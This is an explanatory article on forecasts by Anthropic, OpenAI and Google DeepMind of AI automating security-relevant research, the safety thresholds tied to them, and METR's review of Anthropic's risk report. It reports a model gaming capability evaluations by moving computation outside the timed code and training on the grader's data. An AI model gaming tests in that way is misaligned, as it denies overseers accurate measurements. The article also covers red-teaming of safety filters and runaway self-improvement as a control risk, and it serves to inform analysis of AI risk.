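# AI developers' forecasts of automated research in security-relevant fields, and how they have held up

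## What the forecasts predict and how they are worded

Since 2025, two of the largest developers of advanced AI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have forecast dates by which their systems might do the work of skilled researchers in AI and in other fields that bear on international security. Some of those dates have passed, and others fall in early 2027 and in 2028.

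The best-known statement is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that the company revises through the year. Anthropic calls it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it expects to have met most of its current safety goals by then. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. These statements differ in the capability they describe, the deadline they give, and how much confidence each company expresses in its date.

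### What automating research means

AI research and development is the work companies do to make better AI systems. Part of it is engineering, which includes writing the software that trains models and serves them to users, preparing data, and finding out why training runs failed. Another part is running experiments, often by training several variants of a small model to see whether a change is worth trying at full scale. People also have to decide what to study and which experiments get a share of limited computing power. Research engineering covers the engineering and the running of experiments, but not the choice of what to study.

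AI can take over a share of these tasks without replacing anyone, and it can do a large share without speeding research up by much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an example in its sceptical late-2025 essay *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI at human level across most kinds of thinking.) By then Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their shared codebase, yet the staff estimated that it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

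Replacing the researchers is a much stricter standard. Redwood Research counts AI research and development as fully automated when AI systems can advance the field without human help, at a pace at least comparable to that with human labour. A company could meet this standard without progressing any faster than before.

Research can also speed up while every researcher keeps their job. Faster engineering only partly speeds up research, because progress also depends on computing power and data. Redwood Research estimates that if AI made engineers effectively ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only around 70%. Anthropic's early-2027 forecast joins automation and acceleration with "or", so either one would make it true.

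### Why fast research is a security matter

Governments have long restricted weapons and nuclear research through secrecy rules and export licences, because the first state to make a breakthrough can hold an advantage until its rivals catch up. Automated research could widen that lead and give others less warning. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

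AI is on that list partly because its results can be used to speed up further AI research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, describes a loop in which automated research yields more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which then automate more research. The paper calls such a runaway loop plausible and raises the concern that people would have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond. In October 2026 Anthropic raised the same concern, saying that speed itself "could become an important risk factor", and set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

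Most of the evidence so far concerns AI research alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment by a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its staff understand AI research best and use it as an early proxy for the other fields. The proxy is reasonable for work that people do at a computer but weaker for weapons, robotics and energy. Researchers in those fields also need laboratories and test sites, so a system that could run an AI company's research would not necessarily be able to develop a reactor.

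### Possibility, expectation, probability, target

A forecast worded with "plausible", "could" or "may" asserts a possibility. If Anthropic's "plausible" means a chance of one in four, or one in twenty, then Anthropic itself thinks the capability probably won't arrive in early 2027. The forecast would be wrong only if the capability had never been within reach, and its failure to appear in early 2027 would not establish that. "As soon as" weakens the claim further because it gives an earliest date rather than a deadline.

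If the capability appeared on time, that would confirm that the possibility was real, but not that Anthropic had judged its likelihood well. A fairer test would count how often such possibilities came true across many statements from one forecaster. An observer can also check whether the wording changes as the date approaches. Anthropic kept the early-2027 sentence when it revised its roadmap on 19 October 2026.

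On an ordinary reading, "we expect" means that the speaker thinks something is more likely than not. Anthropic used those words in March 2025 to forecast powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By "powerful AI", the company means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works autonomously in many copies. Such a forecast can be scored by whether the capability exists by the end of the forecast period, provided that somebody has defined what counts.

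Redwood Research tried to settle it. The essay's generous reading of "early 2027" runs to the end of June, and the forecast fails if AI systems by then plainly cannot do any of the following:

- run AI research and development with virtually no human help;
- do nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory, in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

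The essay also points out that Anthropic stated the same forecast both as an expectation and as a possibility. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post about its recommendations to the White House's science office, but in the recommendations themselves it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge" by about that time.

When a forecast states a probability, readers don't have to guess how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Redwood Research put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A 6% forecast scores 0.0036 if powerful AI does not arrive by then and 0.88 if it does. A 50% forecast, which is the essay's provisional reading of Anthropic's expectation, scores 0.25 either way.

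Even when forecasts give numbers, a single outcome can be weak evidence for one over another. The absence of powerful AI in mid-2027 would be about 1.9 times as probable under the 6% forecast as under the 50% forecast (0.94 divided by 0.50). If the 6% forecast were instead compared with a "plausible" that meant 25%, the ratio would be 1.25, which is very weak evidence. The arrival of powerful AI by then would be much stronger evidence, because it would be about eight times as probable under the 50% forecast as under the 6% one.

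A target, unlike a forecast, describes what a company is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's research dates as internal goals and acknowledged that they might be quite wrong. OpenAI meets its target if it has the system it described by the date it named. A missed target is harder to interpret, because the technology may have proved difficult or managers may have moved people to other work. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a different security goal. That delay doesn't show that the project was infeasible. A company that sets its own target also usually decides whether it has met it, so how it defines the target matters more than the date it chooses.

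### The time horizon

Many forecasts of automated research start from the time horizon, a measure METR developed. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need to do them. For example, a good engineer might need four hours to find and repair a fault in an unfamiliar program. If a model completes half of all tasks of that length, its 50% time horizon is four hours, however long the model itself takes.

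The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If every hour carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap is wider in practice. In late 2025, Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 3 hours, less than a fifth of the 16-hour 50% horizon.

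METR's method fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task in human time, H the 50% horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The projected 16 and 3 hours imply a b of about 0.83. On that curve the same model would reach 90% success only on tasks of a little over an hour. Two working days at even odds and one hour with reasonable dependability are thus descriptions of a single system, and a company that wanted to leave the system unsupervised would care more about the hour.

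A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are fairly easy to check, while everyday work inside an AI company is messier. Redwood Research therefore halves METR's figures when it estimates the length of engineering tasks a model could handle there, though it describes the factor as a guess.

### Google DeepMind's dates

Google DeepMind's dates are for general capability rather than research in particular. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. The level they have in mind is Exceptional AGI, which they define as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

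Shah and colleagues collect earlier forecasts and point to their spread rather than offer their own model for the date. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computation in human brains with the computation that AI developers could afford. Her median date for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Surveys asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Shah and colleagues add that AI forecasters have an "underwhelming track record". They cite an analysis of 95 predictions made before 2015, in which experts contradicted one another, could not be distinguished from laypeople, and tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Because nobody can rule out 2030, Shah and colleagues concentrate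 on safety methods that developers could apply to current systems at short notice.

Fortune covered the forecast under the headline *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025). The paper described this as a possibility, not a prediction, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of skill, which the headline reduced to "human skills". The article's opening sentence did keep the word "plausibly".

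Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, words his forecasts as expectations. He told Fast Company Middle East that he expects AGI in 2030, "either plus or minus a year". His dates have since moved closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* records an estimate of five to ten years in December 2025 and one of two to three years in October 2026. The latest date in his range thus moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gives his estimate in May 2026 as around 2030, with 2029 as a possibility.

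There are reasons not to read these as revisions of the 2025 paper. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His own test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. That test requires original science, while the paper's definition requires performance at the top of the skilled population. Hassabis also no longer runs the laboratory from day to day. A change announced in August made him chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Tom's Guide notes that he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the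 subject seriously.

### The dated statements

The table lists the developers' main statements alongside the one from Redwood Research. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its "automated AI researcher" would carry out larger projects with much less direction.

| Who | When | What capability | By when | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
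| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expectation in the blog post, possibility in the formal recommendations |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Expectation |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | About March 2026 | Possibility |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Exceptional AGI | 2030 | Possibility |
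| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Company target |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Redwood Research | Late 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Stated probability, about 6% |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years | Possibility |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of large research teams' work | As soon as early 2027 | Possibility |
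| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | Expectation, with an earlier possibility |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Expectation |

The forecasts in the table predict different things, so the gap between their dates doesn't show whether they agree. For example, OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target with a system well short of Exceptional AGI, and AI could write all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment.

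## Anthropic's projection for early 2027

Anthropic first published its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in February 2026, along with a rewritten version of its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In a single sentence of the roadmap, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027", that its models could either take over everything that "large, top-tier teams" of researchers do or "dramatically accelerate" their work. The projection covers fields that bear on international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

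### What the sentence claims

The phrase "large, top-tier teams" sets a demanding standard. A system that could only replace one junior researcher, or only write code to a team's instructions, would not meet it. To fully automate a large team's work, a system would also have to divide up problems, check results and abandon projects that aren't working.

Anthropic's projection would come true if AI either fully automated research or dramatically accelerated it, so it is at least as likely as the likelier of those two outcomes. If, to use invented figures, full automation by early 2027 has a 5% chance and dramatic acceleration without full automation has a 15% chance, the projection has a 20% chance of coming true, four times the chance of full automation. The list of fields may make the projection easier still to meet, because Anthropic doesn't say that the capability must appear in all of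 them. If AI research alone is enough, the projection could come true while weapons laboratories and robotics companies worked much as they do now.

Anthropic gives no probability for this projection, which it hedges with "plausible" and "could". It also doesn't say how it arrived at the date, whether by extending a trend, surveying its researchers or relying on a test result. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning or tell what evidence would make Anthropic move the date. In May 2026, Anthropic referred in the roadmap's update log to "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed", a period that ends between May 2027 and May 2028. Powerful AI is a different standard from automated research, but the remark is a rough hint that early 2027 is near the start of the range Anthropic has in mind.

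Anthropic kept the projection in its roadmap revisions of 5 May and 19 October 2026, and it was still on the company's website on 24 November. This may not reflect a fresh judgment, since the October revision left the surrounding section almost unchanged, including a description of "today's" models that dates from 22 February. The list of safeguards below the projection still uses the name "provable inference" for a project that Anthropic renamed in the same revision.

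### The research-automation threshold

The projection's wording closely matches a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules mentioned above. A threshold in this policy is a level of capability that Anthropic believes calls for stronger safeguards. In effect, Anthropic is claiming that its models could plausibly reach this threshold as soon as early 2027. The newest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

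Unlike the roadmap, the policy contains tests, but they cover only AI research, which Anthropic uses as a proxy for the other fields. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could by itself improve AI so quickly that the dangers in the other fields would soon follow. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met without any evidence about energy, robotics or weapons.

Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in two ways. Under the substitution test, they must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would pass. The test concerns ability, so Anthropic wouldn't have to dismiss anyone for its models to pass. The models would fail if they could do everything except the work of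 a few senior scientists.

The acceleration test requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate. Anthropic must also consider it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

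Double the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and also make their algorithms three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the effect is the same as a ninefold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

A second such year multiplies the total by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. Monthly growth would rise from about 20% to about 44%.

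In this example, automated researchers might have to triple the pace of progress in algorithms to double overall progress. If they found better algorithms but the supply of chips grew no faster than before, computing power would rise threefold in the year, and efficiency would have to rise 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total. That is three years of ordinary efficiency gains in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

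This makes the acceleration test stricter than a casual reading of the roadmap suggests. The projection is about the work of research teams, but the test requires faster progress in AI as a whole. Redwood Research estimates that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by around 70%. On that estimate, a company whose engineers had sped up that much would still fail the test.

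Anthropic nevertheless treats a doubling as an early sign of danger rather than the danger itself. In its August assessment of its own risks, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company calls the doubling "a potential early warning". Anthropic is most concerned about a runaway loop that multiplies effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold increase would take about 3 years and a ten-billionfold increase about 10.5 years.

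### How Anthropic has revised the threshold

Until February 2026 the policy also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later the company issued version 3.0 of the policy, which has no entry-level threshold but has a separate category for sabotage by AI systems that covers some of the same risk.

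In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic placed the remaining threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), considered this a very high bar and wanted another threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway progress. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it had not added one by version 3.4.

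Other readers found the wording ambiguous because it could refer to either the overall rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic chose the overall rate and spelled out the substitution test. It also replaced the baseline, the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. Anthropic presented the change on its website as a clarification, but acknowledged in the changelog that some of it was substantive.

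The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress runs at ninefold a year for several generations of models before AI does much of the research. Research then becomes more difficult, and the pace would fall to threefold a year without help from AI, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. Progress is now twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). This satisfies the rate condition in version 3.1, even though the overall trend shows no acceleration.

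In version 3.4 Anthropic excluded such a case by requiring that progress also reach double the fastest pace the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the example, that means 81-fold a year. Anthropic reasons that AI might keep offsetting the slowdown without ever producing the runaway loop that the threshold is meant to detect. The company also tightened the last condition. In April the trend only had to be one that "could lead" to greater acceleration, but since July greater acceleration has had to seem likely. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

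These changes affect the projection, even though its wording has stayed the same. If it uses "dramatically accelerate" in the policy's sense, Anthropic has been making a bolder claim since July than it made in April.

Mowshowitz objects in general to how companies revise such rules. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. These policies were originally meant to set the response before commercial pressure could influence it. He accepts that a company may sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but thinks it should need much stronger reasons than it does now, especially when a model is about to reach the limit.

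The history partly supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold when it was becoming hard to show that models were below it, and the July revision made the acceleration test harder to meet. But Anthropic had not found that any model met the April test, and it reasonably argues that a steady trend poses less danger of runaway progress than an accelerating one, even if AI does much of the work behind it. Anthropic also left the substitution test unchanged, so a company whose models could do all the research would still cross the threshold even if progress were flat. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below a threshold.

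### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, but they don't forecast when their models will reach them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

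The High level is the kind of intermediate step that Mowshowitz finds missing from Anthropic's policy. The Critical level is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, a year at twice the normal pace would multiply effective computing power by 81, while a year at five times the normal pace would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. A later essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks. It adds that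 in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only risk category with no outside evaluation, which left OpenAI alone to judge whether the model had reached the self-improvement threshold.

The timing of OpenAI's decision to rewrite its safety framework fits Mowshowitz's prediction, but the company's next step does not. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyber security, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models that were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber security under the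 existing framework, without moving the threshold first. OpenAI has yet to face the same decision over a Critical level of self-improvement.

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The framework's critical capability levels for AI research mark the point at which a model's research abilities could, if poorly managed, weaken society's capacity to deal with AI risks. To judge how close a model is to these levels, Google may consider both test results and how much AI has sped up its own research. In other fields, Google has to allow for the possibility that outsiders will get more out of a model than its testers did, but it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google itself to speed up AI research.

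Google also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may raise the alert threshold. This allows in advance the kind of revision that Mowshowitz criticises, but only for alert thresholds. If a model reaches the critical level, Google requires safeguards on its use before public release or high-risk use inside the company. Google can continue developing the model without those safeguards, but must still judge it secure enough against theft and tampering. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

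### What the projection is for

Anthropic uses the early-2027 date to plan its safety work. Directly after the projection, it lists the safeguards it expects to have in place "by that point". This helps explain the cautious wording. A company preparing for a dangerous capability has reason to plan for the earliest plausible date, even if it thinks a later one more likely, because adding safeguards too early does less harm than adding them too late. A planning date of this kind is therefore weak evidence of when Anthropic expects the capability.

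The list contains six main items:

- experimental projects to protect Anthropic's models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- automated red-teaming, in which AI searches for ways around the company's safeguards;
- automated investigation of attacks by people who misuse its models;
- a set of policy proposals for governments;
- central records of all important AI development inside the company, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft;
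- regular checks that Claude behaves in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have.

Reaching the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, if it withheld important information from the public version of its Risk Report, its regular assessment of catastrophic risk, it would have to obtain an outside review of the report. It would also have to delay development until it could make a strong argument for safety, but only while it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. If all its competitors had strong safeguards, it would have to match them. Mowshowitz notes that these requirements don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since made explicit that it may also pause in other circumstances.

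He also argues that the planned safeguards would do little about the main danger, which is AI that improves faster than people can understand or control it. The safeguards would mainly make it harder to steal or misuse a model and easier to notice one with harmful goals. Anthropic's plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, added to the roadmap in October, addresses the main danger more directly. But Anthropic has promised only to publish a proposal or explain why it decided against one.

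### Progress on the roadmap's goals

Anthropic records its progress in the roadmap's update log and judges for itself whether it has met each goal. The table shows the status of the goals as of 24 November 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met |
| First phase of the experimental security projects | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
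| Checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October |
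| Broad improvement of company security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The best-documented success is in red-teaming. Anthropic compared an automated system with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Both tried to get past the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The result covers only one kind of misuse, and Anthropic has yet to publish a detailed account.

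Some of the work described as "broadly achieved" was unfinished. For one of the experimental projects, Anthropic built a prototype research environment cut off from outside networks to learn how much this isolation would slow its staff. It put most of its effort into computing and did not develop physical security to the same standard. The other project produced a working prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular version of a model.

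Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's constitution after completing only part of it. It kept the constitution up to date and tested its models against the document. It also reviewed a sample of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. To test its arguments for safety, it ran experiments with deliberately misaligned models, but these were less extensive than planned. In May Anthropic also decided not to set a new goal on how long it keeps user data. It had finished the study meant to produce one, and said it would pursue the work outside the roadmap.

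Anthropic therefore counts three of the six safeguards it expected by early 2027 as achieved. It has retired the dated goal for a fourth, and the other two are due on 1 January. Meeting either would bring the total to four, enough for the "most" that it promised. Even if Anthropic meets the monitoring goal, it may fall short of the projection, because the goal is only "moving toward" full monitoring, while the expected safeguard is "achieving" it.

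The broad security improvement is due last, on 1 July 2027. It aims to harden Anthropic's systems against theft and tampering, and in October the company extended it to the physical security of data centres. If Anthropic's models reached the research-automation threshold in early 2027, they would do so several months before this work was due. For models at that level, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to resist even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

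## Anthropic's tests of its own threshold, and METR's review

Anthropic itself decides whether one of its models has reached the research-automation threshold. It used to rely mainly on models' scores on research tasks. By early 2026 its best models were scoring at or near the top of most of these tests, so the scores could no longer distinguish a very good assistant from a model that could replace a researcher. Anthropic now also uses staff surveys, the slope of a capability index, data on how much work its models do inside the company, and examples of the models' mistakes.

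Anthropic's interpretation of this evidence changed quickly. In February 2026 it rated the risk from automated research as very low, but in November it told prospective investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

### Why task scores stopped settling the question

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* gives task results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. It also came close to the maximum score on most tasks in an internal machine-learning suite.

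The third result came from another suite, which Anthropic had built partly from scaled-down versions of its researchers' own projects. The suite's designer judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which didn't prove that it could match one but meant the test could no longer rule it out. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, but was still far from being able to do all of Anthropic's AI research.

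Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, followed in April. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of its system card (the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new model), gives these scores:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, a low-level program for AI chips (best speedup) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
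| Language-model training (average speedup) | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Novel compiler (pass rate) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview did best on all five tasks. But Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of them, so these tests can miss a modest improvement between models or even make it look like a decline.

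Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat. In the language-model task, it moved all the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the final scores. Even a 399-fold speedup achieved without cheating would show only that a model can improve a program it is given, not that it can identify which program is worth improving.

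### The survey behind the February rating

Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on the opinions of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. An earlier survey had concentrated on heavy users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some respondents had used pre-final versions of Opus 4.6.

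The question was about a junior employee, although the threshold concerns all of Anthropic's researchers. The reasoning is that if a model cannot replace the most junior researcher, it cannot replace all of them.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the standard. They thought the model had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases and was poor at revising a plan when it learned something new. In their view, it also could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

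The result was unanimous only after Anthropic contacted five of the 16 respondents, who had at first given an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic said these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic also looked for signs that its models were improving faster. It estimated how much more computing power each older model would have needed to match its successor, and plotted the results over time. Its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

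On this evidence, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It thought the risk would still be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

### METR's review of the February report

METR agreed with the rating but not with the case for it. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, says the reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had relied on the report's evidence alone.

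METR's most damaging objection is that the lowest answer Anthropic offered its staff covered every probability from 0 to 50%. The survey would have given the same result if every respondent had put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, or at 1%, which would justify a "very low" rating. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", a tier of stricter safeguards, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers would help it decide whether the tier applied. A label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

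METR had similar reservations about the follow-up. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to tick a box. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the exchanges. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. METR called this a significant flaw in the original report, and Anthropic was expected to correct it. By METR's count, fifteen people gave a chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

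Better survey design would not fully solve the problem, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. METR had already found this in a controlled trial with software developers. METR was especially sceptical that staff could estimate what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's other main objection was that AI progress could speed up dramatically long before AI reaches that point. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction of research. Such systems would fail a test of full replacement but could still cause the dangers Anthropic describes. The acceleration test in Anthropic's policy covers this case, but the February report included little evidence on it beyond the low-confidence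 estimate of steady progress.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research of this kind, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Evidence from public use comes too late for a decision about a new model, and there is none for a model that Anthropic doesn't release.

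Anthropic gave METR's reviewers a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for acceleration. They could also question staff in a shared chat channel. In return, Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the review and to veto its publication, but it used neither right. Anthropic had agreed that METR could say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

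Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by the time METR's review appeared. METR's conclusions explicitly excluded Mythos Preview, about which Anthropic's staff were less certain. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software, according to *RSP Evaluations*. The model's main weaknesses compared with senior researchers still included managing week-long tasks.

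### Measuring acceleration with a capability index

For the acceleration test, Anthropic measures how fast models are improving with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Anthropic plots the scores of its best models against time, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The speedup is the second slope divided by the first, so a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

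The difficulty is choosing the breakpoint. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* shows this with Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, just below a doubling. If the break moves one model later, to Opus 4.6, the same scores show growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. So few models fall after either breakpoint that a single strong one can determine the result.

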